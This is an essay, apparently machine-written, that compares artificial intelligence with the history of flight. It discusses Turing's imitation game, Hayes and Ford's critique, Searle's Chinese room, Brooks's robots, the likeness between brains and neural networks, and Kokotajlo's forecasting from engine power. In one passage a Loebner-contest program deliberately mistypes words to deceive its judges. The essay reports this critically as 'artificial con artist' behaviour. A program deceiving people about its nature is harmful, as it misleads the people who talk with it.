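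His comparison helps explain why some imitations fail. The parts within each technology suit one another. Muscles pull back and forth, which suits a swinging tail or leg, while motors spin, which suits wheels and propellers. A robotic fish combines a motor from one technology with a tail from the other and loses energy where the two meet.

### Leaves and solar panels

These reasons come from things that move, so it is useful to test them on things that don't, such as leaves and solar panels, which both collect energy from sunlight. If the account is right, panels should collect more energy per square metre, because they have a single purpose and are made in factories at high temperatures, while leaves should be better at building and repairing themselves. This is a weak test because most people already know the result, but fewer know how large the difference is or what causes it.

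A good commercial solar panel turns more than 20 per cent of the sunlight that strikes it into electricity. The plant scientists Zhu, Long and Ort (2008) calculated that most crops, including wheat and rice, could store at most 4.6 per cent as plant matter. About half of the energy in sunlight arrives at wavelengths that leaves cannot use. Leaves reflect some of the rest and lose much more in turning it into sugar. Real crops usually store much less than 4.6 per cent, often about 1 per cent over a year.

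This comparison favours the panel because it ignores the fact that electricity is harder to store than sugar. Blankenship, Tiede and colleagues (2011) made it fairer by supposing that the panel's electricity was used to split water and make hydrogen, a fuel that can be stored. The overall efficiency fell to about 10 per cent, still roughly twice the theoretical limit for most crops.

Some of the leaf's losses come from its evolutionary history. An enzyme called Rubisco captures carbon dioxide from the air, but it often captures oxygen instead, and the plant has to use energy to undo the result. Rubisco evolved when the air contained hardly any oxygen, so this flaw did little harm at first. Plants have never replaced the enzyme, but maize and many other species have evolved ways to concentrate carbon dioxide around it, as Jacob would have expected of a tinkerer.

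Tcherkez, Farquhar and Andrews (2006) argued that Rubisco may nevertheless be close to optimal, because changes that make it more selective for carbon dioxide also tend to make it slower. South, Cavanagh and colleagues (2019) instead gave tobacco plants a shorter chemical route for processing the by-product formed when Rubisco reacts with oxygen rather than carbon dioxide. In field trials, the plants grew about 40 per cent more mass. A system can therefore have room for improvement even when one of its parts is close to optimal. However, the tobacco grew in a tended field, so the trials don't show whether the change would help a wild plant survive.

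A solar panel cannot make another panel. Manufacturers extract silicon from quartz in furnaces at nearly 2,000°C, and somebody has to install the panel and eventually replace it. A tree makes its leaves at air temperature from water, carbon dioxide and soil minerals, and grows new ones when insects eat them. The panel is far better for getting the most energy from a roof, but nothing people have built comes close to a plant for covering a hillside without a factory or any maintenance.

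The table summarises the cases described so far, and other cases may not fit it. Several conditions often apply at once, some favouring the machine and others the animal.

| Condition | Which side it tends to favour | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only one measure of success counts | Machine | Sprinting robots, sailplanes, solar panels |
| High temperatures give better materials or engines | Machine | Carbon fibre, silicon, steam and petrol engines |
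| Other people supply the fuel, repairs or roads | Machine | Steam engines, cars, racing robots |
| The load is heavy and the route is open | Machine | Airliners, submarines |
| One small body needs many abilities | Animal | Fish, migrating butterflies |
| The surroundings are rough or change without warning | Animal | Running over rubble, hauling logs in a forest |
| The system has to feed, repair and reproduce itself | Animal or plant | Elephants in Myanmar, leaves |

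## The case that artificial intelligence need not copy the brain

In 1950, in one of the founding papers of artificial intelligence, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that he did not wish to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Since then, some writers have used flight to argue that researchers should stop imitating people, while others have used it to argue that researchers were imitating the wrong things about people. Neuroscientists who want AI to borrow more from brains have had to respond to the same comparison.

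### Turing's aeroplane

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, now called the Turing test. In its best-known version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing chose typed messages to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. Losing a beauty contest would not make a machine stupid, just as losing a race against an aeroplane does not make a man stupid. He used these examples to explain what a fair test should leave out, not to claim that a machine could think in its own way, as an aeroplane flies in its own way.

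Turing came closer to that claim in his next paragraph. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. A machine might likewise lose the game while doing something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that if some machine could play the game well, the objection would not matter. Losing the game therefore does not show that a machine cannot think, although winning counts in its favour.

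Turing also gave a reason to think that the brain's materials are unimportant. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage planned an entirely mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine. With enough storage and time, it could have carried out any calculation that an electronic computer can. Turing concluded that people were wrong to attach significance to the use of electricity in both computers and nervous systems. He considered this a superficial likeness and thought they should look instead for "mathematical analogies of function". His argument relies on what he called universality, the ability of one digital computer, with a suitable program and enough storage, to reproduce the behaviour of any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states.

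Turing admitted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, because a small change in the impulse reaching a neuron can make a large difference to what the neuron does next. He responded with the example of a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities and may give a slightly different value for π each time. A digital computer could imitate its answers without copying its workings, by choosing at random between values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with suitable odds for each. This argument does not establish how large or fast a computer has to be to do the same for a brain.

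### A Turing test for flight

By the 1990s at least one textbook defined artificial intelligence as the attempt to build a machine that could pass Turing's test. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford argued that this goal was damaging the field.

Hayes and Ford began with the imitation game's faults as an experiment. It tests for the absence of a difference, so the result depends on how good the judge is at finding one. It also gives no credit for partial success, since a player who seems wrong a tenth of the time will almost always lose. And it rewards deception: the winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on the game, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges at the competition took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs. They concluded that a program that could pass would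 be "an artificial con artist".

Early inventors of flying machines put beaks on them and tried to make the wings flap. Hayes and Ford thought this was sensible at the time, because someone who knows almost nothing about flight can copy as much of the bird as possible and find out which parts matter. Such a person could define artificial flight as making a machine that flies like a bird. To pass the matching test, a machine would have to be indistinguishable from a bird in flight. Aeroplanes can travel at three times the speed of sound, but they cannot land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea. Hayes and Ford doubted that any aircraft would ever pass, but few people would call aeronautics a failure for that reason.

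The same reasoning applies to programs that are useful because they do what people cannot. Making a machine hide its skill at arithmetic to seem human is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. As Hayes and Ford pointed out, there are already plenty of human beings, so a perfect copy of one would add little. A dog would lose every imitation game, but dogs perceive, learn and communicate, and a machine with a dog's abilities would be worth having.

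Hayes and Ford proposed a division of labour instead of imitation. They compared psychology to the study of birds and AI to aeronautical engineering, with computer science supplying the theory that both need, as aerodynamics does for both feathered and metal wings. They concluded that AI should use whatever methods worked. Researchers were then disputing whether translation programs should represent the meaning of a sentence or rely on statistics from large collections of text. Statistical methods later came to dominate machine translation.

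Their case against imitation as a goal is strong and hardly depends on history, which they oversimplify. They write that nobody discovered the airfoil (the curved cross-section of a wing) in nature, but birds had suggested the curve to early builders. Their comparison with aerodynamics is even weaker. The Wrights could calculate a wing's lift from their tables. Computer scientists can prove how many steps some problems require, but they have no formula for calculating a machine's intelligence from its design.

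Since 1995 machines have also passed a version of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time. The judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of young person, and 36 per cent of the time without that instruction. Both figures exceed the 30 per cent that Turing predicted for about the year 2000. The gap between them supports Hayes and Ford, because the model was no more intelligent when playing a character.

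Language models also complicate the argument. They learn mainly by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Imitating human behaviour may be a poor final goal, but it has proved a very productive way to train a machine. The history of flight has no equivalent, since nobody built an aeroplane by making a machine reproduce recordings of birds. The designers of language models did not need to know how a brain produces the writing that their models imitate.

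### Beer cans and pigeons

The British philosopher Blay Whitby had been comparing AI with flight since the 1980s, first in a 1987 article with Masoud Yazdani subtitled *Building Birds out of Beer Cans*. Whitby credited Lilienthal with studying birds closely, but stressed that people understood bird flight only after they had a theory of aerodynamics. In his example, when a glider pilot climbed in a column of rising warm air in 1928, many biologists still believed that birds soared because the sun heated the air inside their hollow bones.

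Whitby also compared the purposes of natural and artificial flight. Aeroplanes and birds both cover long distances, but only people need to steer a spacecraft back into the atmosphere. He expected the most useful AI to do work that neither replaces nor resembles human thought, and warned that researchers who imitated people would produce statues when the world needed tools. He thought that nobody might ever build a machine that could pass the whole Turing test, partly because it would have so little use. He was wrong about demand, since a great many people want a machine that converses as a person does and use it as a tool.

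The best-known version of the argument is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They write that the quest for artificial flight succeeded when inventors stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They add that aeronautics textbooks do not set out to make machines that could "fool even other pigeons". Russell and Norvig use the comparison to support their proposal that AI should build machines that act rationally, which means choosing the action expected to best achieve their objective. Engineers can judge a machine by this standard without comparing it to a person, just as they can measure an aircraft's speed and load without comparing it to a bird.

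Judging a machine by how well it meets an objective works well when the task defines the objective, as in chess. For other tasks, someone has to choose one. Russell and Norvig give the example of a driverless car that would never leave the garage if safety were its only objective. Aeroplane designers face a milder form of this problem, because no single number captures what an airline wants, but speed, range and fuel use are at least easy to measure.

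### Submarines and words

Dijkstra's remark about submarines comes from a different dispute, over what computing science is. In *The threats to computing science*, a speech to computer scientists in Austin, Dijkstra (1984) complained that the subject's founders had confused everyone about this. In his view, John von Neumann had drawn wild analogies between computers and brains. Turing had looked for a way to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra called "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He thought the real task was to write programs simple enough for people to understand.

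The speech does not support the way people often use the line, which is to suggest that machines will equal human thought whatever anyone calls it. In it, Dijkstra attacks as a "dogma" the belief that machines can do whatever people do, only better and more cheaply. In a later essay, *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim*, which van Tuyl translated in 2012, he recalls that a magazine asked him to write about whether computers can think. He refused, saying the question mattered as little as whether submarines can swim. The editor, a sociologist, replied that he found the submarine question very interesting too.

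Dijkstra did not explain in the speech why the two questions are alike, but Norvig (2015) argued in *Ask Not Can Machines Think* that both are about how people choose to use words. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, explains that in English "swim" has come to mean moving through water by moving parts of the body, whereas "fly" has no such restriction. English speakers therefore say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. Russian speakers do say that ships swim, but this difference in wording does not change the problems naval engineers face.

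The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar point in *Powers and Prospects* (1996). He asked whether aeroplanes fly, and whether people do, given that a champion chicken flies only about ten times as far as the best long jumper leaps. He thought the answers to such questions depend on whether speakers decide to stretch a word. Shortly after Dijkstra's death, palma (2002) suggested in a mailing-list message, *on subs and witticism*, that the submarine comparison was originally Chomsky's. The message gives no date or quotation, and Dijkstra's speech came twelve years before Chomsky's book.

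What people call a machine's work does not show how well the machine performs. If English speakers agreed that submarines swim, submarines would not turn any faster. Someone who doubts that a machine can translate a contract or find a fault in an engine needs to test it, and the result will be the same whether or not people call the work thinking. The choice of word also gives an optimist no reason to expect the machine to pass.

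The question may not be only about usage. Some people use "think" to imply a subject who experiences something, and whether a machine has experiences does not depend on how people use the word. Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Several chatbots now display the word "thinking" while they prepare an answer. This confirms his forecast about language, somewhat later than he predicted, but does not show whether machines have experiences.

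### Simulating and doing

The American philosopher John Searle accepted that a program might behave exactly as a person does, but denied that this would be enough for a mind. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and passes back answers that a Chinese reader finds sensible, yet he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole system of man and rules might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still know no Chinese.

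*Philosophical Foundations* quotes another of his comparisons. Nobody supposes that a computer simulation of a storm "will leave us all wet", so why suppose that a simulation of a mind has mental processes? Flight offers a closer example. A flight simulator can calculate every force on an aeroplane without leaving the ground, but an aeroplane actually flies, and does so without simulating a bird. Anyone who argues from aeroplanes to thinking machines therefore assumes that an AI system resembles the aeroplane and not the simulator.

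Whether simulating a capability amounts to having it depends on the capability. A simulated storm produces numbers rather than water, so it can't make anyone wet. But the product of addition is a number, so a computer that simulates addition is adding. Russell and Norvig make the same point about chess. It also applies to much of what people want from AI, such as proofs and translations, which can be correct regardless of what produced them. Searle's distinction between simulating a process and reproducing it therefore sets no limit on capabilities whose products are information.

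A machine might still need to copy some of the brain's powers to have understanding and experience. Searle believed that brains produce these through their particular physical powers, and that a machine would need equivalent powers, though not necessarily neurons. Russell and Norvig leave the question open because the answer depends on one's theory of mental states. They note that chemists accept synthetic urea as urea because it has the right properties, whereas a wine chemically identical to Château Latour would not be Château Latour, because it came from the wrong place. Hayes and Ford suspected that the imitation game, which asks the machine to pretend, had encouraged Searle's view, which may explain the view's appeal but does not answer his argument.

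### Seats and windows

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised his own field with a story about an aeroplane. Researchers trying to achieve artificial flight in the 1890s travel by time machine to the 1980s, where they spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They return convinced that flight on a grand scale is possible and try to copy what they saw. They make great progress on the seats and double-paned windows, while a few who glimpsed an engine with its cover off become preoccupied with it.

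The 747 in this story stands for the human mind. The plane shows that machines can fly, but it is a poor guide to building one because a passenger sees so little of what keeps it in the air. Brooks thought AI researchers were in the same position. They noticed that people reason, talk and play chess, so they wrote programs to do those things.

Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and by Brooks's dates early humans arrived only 2.5 million years ago, in the last 0.1 per cent of that time. He inferred that most of the difficulty lay in moving around a changing world and reacting to it, and that reasoning and language would be fairly simple for a creature that could already do this. He built his robots' control systems in layers. The lowest avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and higher ones gave it somewhere to go. Each layer connected sensors to motors directly,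 without a central model of the world. One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, went round the offices collecting empty drink cans.

Brooks did not ask anyone to copy the brain, and he wrote that he had no particular interest in how human beings work. His parable shows that imitation fails when the imitator does not know which features matter. It cannot show which features of intelligence are essential, like the engines, and which are incidental, like the seats, and his own guess has held up badly. Language models learned to converse, write programs and do mathematics without first learning to cross a room. The time evolution took to produce an ability is apparently a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. Brooks identified the people who had glimpsed the engine as connectionists, who worked on neural networks, and that approach turned out to be productive.

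### Is a neural network a wing?

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces the idea to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical device that either fires or does not. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both are active, and "or" if it fires when either is active. The model also influenced ordinary computers. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, von Neumann's 1945 design for the modern digital computer cited only one work, a foundational paper in computational neuroscience.

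Two later ideas also came from the study of brains. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between neurons grow stronger with use. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, unveiled in 1958, learned by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of its connections according to whether its predictions were right. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found that a cat's visual system passes signals through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details. Convolutional networks, which recognise objects in images, use a simplified form of this arrangement. Their early layers detect edges, and later ones detect shapes such as ears or faces.

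The method that made deep networks trainable has a different origin. When a network with many layers makes a mistake, something has to determine how much each weight contributed. Backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues made widely known in 1986, does this by working backwards from the output. Take a chain of two connections with weights of 2 and 3. An input of 1 gives an output of

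1 × 2 × 3 = 6

Suppose the right answer is 5. A small change in the first weight changes the output three times as much, and a small change in the second changes it twice as much. Backpropagation lowers each weight in proportion to its influence, for example by 0.15 and 0.10, and the output becomes

1 × 1.85 × 2.90 ≈ 5.37

Repeating the step brings it closer to 5. The correction to the first weight depended on the value of the second, which lies further along the chain. Under Hebb's rule, a connection changes only according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Neuroscientists know of no way for the exact strength of a later connection to reach an earlier one in a brain, so many doubt that brains use backpropagation in this form.

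Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are less like the brain than earlier neural networks. For each word in a passage, a transformer calculates how much weight to give to the other words it can see, and it handles many words at once. The Transmitter describes transformers as surprisingly powerful and very unlike brains, since they lack internal dynamics and cannot tell time.

| Feature | Brain | Artificial network | What they share |
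|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | Living cell with varied, graded signals | Weighted sum followed by a simple function | Principle, much simplified |
| Where learning is stored | Largely in the strengths of connections | In the weights of connections | Principle |
| How learning changes them | Partly understood, and at least partly local | Backpropagation | Little that anyone has established |
| Vision | Layers that respond to increasingly complex details | Layers that detect increasingly complex shapes | Principle and rough arrangement |
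| Language | Not well understood | Transformer | Little in the design |

A network of adjustable connections resembles the wing in that engineers took the idea from animals, then measured and reshaped it for themselves. Backpropagation and the transformer look more like inventions. But no theory explains why adjustable connections should be the essential part, and the evidence for them is mainly that they work.

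People have drawn opposite conclusions from that evidence. Hurt, in *AI and the Human Brain*, quotes the writer Brian Christian, who considers it no accident that "the most biologically inspired models" have performed best. He is right if those models are compared with programs of hand-written rules, which beat grandmasters at chess but did poorly at recognising objects. But among neural networks, transformers displaced recurrent networks in language work, even though recurrent networks are more like brains in having internal dynamics. Borrowing one broad principle from the brain helped, but greater resemblance beyond that has not reliably improved performance.

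Some researchers want a machine to do more than perform well. Chopra (2014), in *dont be a crabby patty about ai*, distinguishes AI as engineering from AI as cognitive science, which must implement an abstract version of a human thought process in another material. He compares the second kind to an aeroplane, which implements abstract principles of flight in aluminium. But those principles apply to any wing, not just to birds' wings. If there are general principles of thought, a machine could likewise follow them without following the human version.

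### The case for borrowing more

*The human brain may not be such a great model* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2020) grants that aeroplanes fly despite looking little like birds, but maintains that learning principles from biology is probably the fastest way to understand intelligence. That claim is about speed, so a machine that succeeded by another route does not refute it.

The American neuroscientist Anthony Zador has named a specific principle. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he observed that animals do much of what they do without having had time to learn it. Spiders hunt soon after hatching, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. These abilities must come largely from the genome, yet the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so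 a full list would need

10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, or 6 × 10⁹ bits in all. A full list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit. Genes must therefore carry compact rules for wiring a brain, and Zador suggested that such rules might suit many tasks because they have to be compact. If engineers could find similar rules, a network might need far less training. The arithmetic shows that brains start with useful structure in compressed form, but not that a machine with plenty of data and electricity needs to do the same.

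*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to deal with the physical world as well as its living counterpart does. An artificial beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam. This is close to the test for flight that Hayes and Ford thought absurd, but it avoids one of their objections because researchers can begin with simple animals and measure partial progress. It also makes sense if the aim is a machine with an animal's whole range of abilities. Engineers who want an aircraft to cope with gusts as an albatross does have gone back to studying the bird, which was unnecessary when the aim was only to fly fast and carry loads.

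Brains contain much that artificial networks leave out. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. Even in a maggot, one neuron that signals how far the body has stretched has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. Chemicals called neuromodulators spread through whole regions of the brain and change how its circuits behave over seconds or minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine says that a person would have "no idea where to put that in a neural network".

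Aeroplanes leave out nearly everything in a bird, so listing the features of the brain that artificial networks lack does not show that they need them. The test is whether adding a feature helps, and there is some evidence that it can. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University found in preliminary work that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. The group has also argued, so far in theory, that signals like those of neuromodulators would help a network keep learning new things. Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that networks had no way to reason as a brain does and that biological detail would play a huge role in enabling it. That argument is now much weaker, because language models have since become far better at mathematics and programming without such detail.

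The neuroscientists have a better case on energy, because no large network runs on anything close to the brain's 20 watts. But the neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov points out that the comparison is difficult, because nobody has settled whether to count a lifetime of learning, or hundreds of millions of years of evolution, as the brain's training. Extra biological detail also requires more computing power, so a more faithful copy running on ordinary chips could use more energy than a crude one. Ramaswamy himself wants to find the level of detail that justifies the computing power it requires.

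### Expecting a robot arm to bleed

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a warning from the same examples. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine someone who has seen human arms but never a robotic one, and expects a robot arm to bleed when cut. They argue that people who know only human minds will likewise expect an AI to have many human traits. Hayes and Ford wanted researchers to stop building such traits into machines, but this warning is meant to keep everyone else from assuming that machines already have them.

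The warning is sound, because a machine that does the same work as a person need not have anything else in common with one. An AI that plans well need not get bored or want company. The examples help less in deciding which traits a particular system has. Anyone who knows that a robot arm is made of steel and motors can see that it has no blood. But Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that nobody knows how modern AIs work inside, so nobody can rule out most human traits by inspection.

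They also concede that people can still learn from animals, such as "a thing or two about aerodynamics" from a bird, or something about joints and leverage from a human arm. There are signs of similar overlap between brains and networks. Ev Fedorenko, who studies language and the brain at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her team reported that different neural networks develop activity resembling one another's and the brain's, and that networks and people process sentences in partly similar ways. The networks had learned from human language, so some of the likeness may come from the text. Robot arms and aeroplanes have no comparable source of likeness to the animals they replaced, so they are a doubtful guide to how alien a language model will be.

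## Forecasting artificial intelligence from the history of flight

Most people who compare AI with aeroplanes want to know whether a machine can think without copying a brain, but the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the comparison to ask when one might. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), he observed that the first aeroplane flew at about the time engines became as powerful for their weight as bird muscles, and suggested that thinking machines might likewise arrive at about the time computers became as powerful as brains. The engines of 1903 fit this account less well than he thought, and forecasters before and after him who compared computers with the brain have a mixed record.

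### Shorty and Longs

Kokotajlo invented two characters, Shorty, who expects powerful AI soon, and Longs, who does not. Longs lists ways in which brains differ from artificial networks. For example, brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, and they can reassign their parts after an injury. The two then have the same conversation in the late 1800s, about flying machines. Longs objects that birds flap, grow new feathers and soar for long distances in a way nobody understands. These objections were true, but people still built aeroplanes.

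Kokotajlo argues that evolution produces complicated, efficient designs even where a crude one would do. Suppose a very simple network could match a person if it were ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. Natural selection would still have worked against it. A brain that large would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times as long would expose children to predators for far longer. Evolution tests millions of individuals anyway, so it can find intricate, efficient designs without extra trials. Much of the brain's complexity may also serve to make people want things that lead to having children, and have little to do with intelligence.

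Brains would therefore look complicated whether AI was easy or hard to build. They are certain to be intricate if AI needs an intricate design, and still very likely to be, say 95 per cent, if it does not. Learning that brains are intricate then multiplies the odds that AI is hard by only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. This is a good argument for dropping one reason to expect AI to take a long time, but it can't be used to predict when AI will arrive.

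To forecast a date, Kokotajlo needs a key variable, the quantity whose growth decides when a machine first matches the animal. For flight, he takes this to be the engine's power-to-weight ratio. For AI, he proposes the size of the network and the length of its training, and his milestone is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. He also expects a working design to become easier to find as the key variable grows. But he does not claim that a more powerful engine would have made any particular failed machine fly, and he says that Leonardo da Vinci's would not have flown even with 100 times the power.

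According to Kokotajlo, someone who argues from a feature that brains have and machines lack must show that powerful AI probably needs the feature and that engineers will not find it soon after they reach the milestone. His example is learning from little data. The weak version of the argument is only that people learn from far fewer examples than machines do. The stronger version has three more premises: AI cannot transform the world until it can run companies or write papers on AI theory, nobody can supply enough examples of such work, and decades of research have not closed the gap. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but was not persuaded. It has weakened since, because language models already help to write research papers even though they still learn from far more text than anyone could read.

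### Three engines

Kokotajlo chose his variable before he had the data. He looked up the Wrights' engine, found that it was close to bird muscle, and then hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. The resulting graph shows engines improving steadily, with flight arriving at about the point where they match bird muscle. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

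Kokotajlo acknowledged gaps in the data but doubted that they would change the overall picture. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. For most steam engines he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, which understates the engine's power relative to its weight. The figure for muscle came from one species of bird.

The Wright engine's power-to-weight ratio could be anywhere from 75 to 188 watts per kilogram, depending on the engine's speed and on which parts one counts. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), gives a range of 8.25 to 16 horsepower and a weight of 140 to 180 pounds. Museums Victoria gives the lower weight and a little over 11 horsepower at 1,000 revolutions per minute. *Wright Engines & Props* adds that the engine's power dropped somewhat once it was hot. Animal muscle delivers about 50 to 350 watts per kilogram, by the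 figures that Burden collected for running animals, so the engine was roughly level with muscle, though both ranges are wide.

Two machines with more power had already failed. *The Vertical Type*, a history of early aircraft engines, reports that Hiram Maxim's machine had two steam engines that weighed 640 pounds and developed 362 horsepower. The other machine was the Aerodrome, built for Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian. Langley's assistant, Charles Manly, spent years on its petrol engine, which Google Arts & Culture describes as having the best power-to-weight ratio in the world until 1906.

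| Machine | Power | Per kilogram of engine | Per kilogram of loaded aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 362 hp | 930 W, without the boiler | About 70 W | Rose inches off its track and crashed |
| Langley, 1903 | 52 hp | 415 W, with radiator and water | 104 W | Fell into a river twice |
| Wrights, 1903 | 12 hp | 110 W, with water and oil | 26 W | Flew |

The aircraft that flew had the least power for its weight. Comparing by the weight of the loaded aircraft is fairer, because that weight includes Maxim's boiler.

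The Wrights could manage with so little because their machine wasted less of it. To fly level, an aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio multiplied by the efficiency of its propellers must be at least

9.8 × speed ÷ power per kilogram of aircraft

For the Wrights this was 9.8 × 13.7 ÷ 26, or about 5. Langley's machine left its launching track at 35 feet (10.7 metres) per second, so it needed only 9.8 × 10.7 ÷ 104, or about 1. It had enough power for even a very poor wing and propeller. The Wrights would have needed 24 horsepower instead of 12 if their wings and propellers together had been half as good. The power an aeroplane needs depends on how much its designer knows, so the power of a bird's muscles cannot be a fixed threshold.

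Manly had the engine running by January 1902, almost two years before the Wrights made the first piloted, powered flight on 17 December 1903. He then lost about a year to broken shafts, bearings and propellers. The engine worked well both times he tried to fly the Aerodrome, but the aircraft crashed. On 7 October 1903 it dropped into the Potomac from the roof of a houseboat with Manly on board. On 8 December it reared up until it was vertical, fell on its back and trapped him under water among blocks of ice.

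People disagree about the cause. Manly blamed the launching gear, and the Science Museum Group's description of a model of the Aerodrome also says that the aircraft fouled the launcher both times. *Langley Aerodrome A*, a page that draws on the National Air and Space Museum, blames Langley's decision to enlarge his successful unpiloted models, whose structure and controls did not suit a full-sized machine. Another page titled *Langley Aerodrome A* calls the aircraft structurally weak and aerodynamically unsound, and says that Glenn Curtiss got it to fly in 1914 only after making important changes. The crashes show that four times the Wrights' power per kilogram did not make up for a weak frame and a bad launch, but they cannot show whether Manly could have controlled the Aerodrome, because it never reached steady flight in 1903.

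The Wrights already considered balance, not power, the main unsolved problem. According to Hobbs, Wilbur told engineers in 1901 that several builders had made motors weighing half as much per horsepower as the one he needed. If so, a lack of power did not hold the brothers back during their last two years of work.

Kokotajlo can still defend a weaker claim about the decade in which flight would arrive. Maxim was rich and Langley had public money, but by 1903 two bicycle makers could build a good enough engine in about two months, with a local foundry to cast the body. Better engines made attempts cheap, and cheap attempts bring more people to the remaining problems. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906, when Europeans knew something of the Wrights' gliders but had not seen their aeroplane. Flight would probably have come within a few years even without the Wrights. This supports the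 weaker claim, though a forecaster who had applied Kokotajlo's rule to Maxim's engines would have expected flight in the 1890s.

### Fusion, evolution and hindsight

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. An optimist could have said long ago that the key variables were temperature and pressure, that stronger magnets would supply them, and that only details remained. Physicists have since improved both enormously but still have no fusion power station. The National Ignition Facility in California reached a milestone in December 2022, when it got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target struck with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

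A goose shows that flight is possible at a size people can build, and a brain shows that thought is possible with 1.4 kilograms of matter. The sun does not show that a compact fusion reactor is possible, because it produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre even at its centre and gives out so much energy only because it is so large. Fusion is still a counterexample to any general rule that success follows soon after engineers reach a milestone. Legged robots are another, because their motors exceeded muscle in power for their weight long before the robots could outrun people.

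The evolutionary record is also less encouraging about intelligence than about flight. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight separately, which suggests that there are many ways to do it and that none requires great luck. Only one living species has built a technological civilisation, but this evidence is hard to interpret, because the first species to do so will always be the only one when it starts to consider the question. Rarity in evolution also does not reliably indicate difficulty in engineering. For example, people have made wheels for more than 5,000 years, although no large animal has them.

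The third objection is that Kokotajlo picked his key variable with hindsight. He had not seen the data, but he knew when the Wrights flew and that engines had been improving. Someone who studied gliders might have chosen hours of practice in the air, and someone who studied wings might have chosen the lift-to-drag ratio. But people did single out the power-to-weight ratio in advance, as the magazine reader of 1853 did. Nobody has yet fixed the rule first and then applied it to many inventions. Kokotajlo called flight weak evidence and asked for a study of this kind, like the one that AI Impacts planned.

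Rodney Brooks accepts the history and rejects the forecast. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II* (2018), agrees that control was the missing piece in flight. He thinks that AI lacks "at least a hundred such things". To make this concrete, he describes two jobs that a generally intelligent machine should be able to do:

- A care robot would look after an ageing man at home for ten or twenty years. It would recognise visitors from a glimpse, work out what he meant when he forgot a noun, lift him out of bed, and decide whether to keep a secret from his doctor.
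- A planning system would design a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever designed one. It would choose the layout, machines and staff, and defend its choices in conversation.

Brooks did not arrive at his figure of a hundred pieces by counting, and his argument assumes that engineers must find them one by one. The development of language models is evidence against this, since a single training method gave them the ability to translate, program and converse. They can now follow muddled speech and discuss a long planning document, which covers much of what the second job needs. The first job remains a stronger objection, because a robot that sprints down a track and crashes into a padded barrier is still far from being able to lift a frail person safely.

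### Counting the brain's computation

The idea of timing AI by the brain is much older than Kokotajlo's essay. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the best understood part of the nervous system, to estimate that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He extended the trend in computers and expected a supercomputer of that speed, and with it human-level AI, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed by then, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky dates the hardware to 2008, though Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed that speed in 2002.

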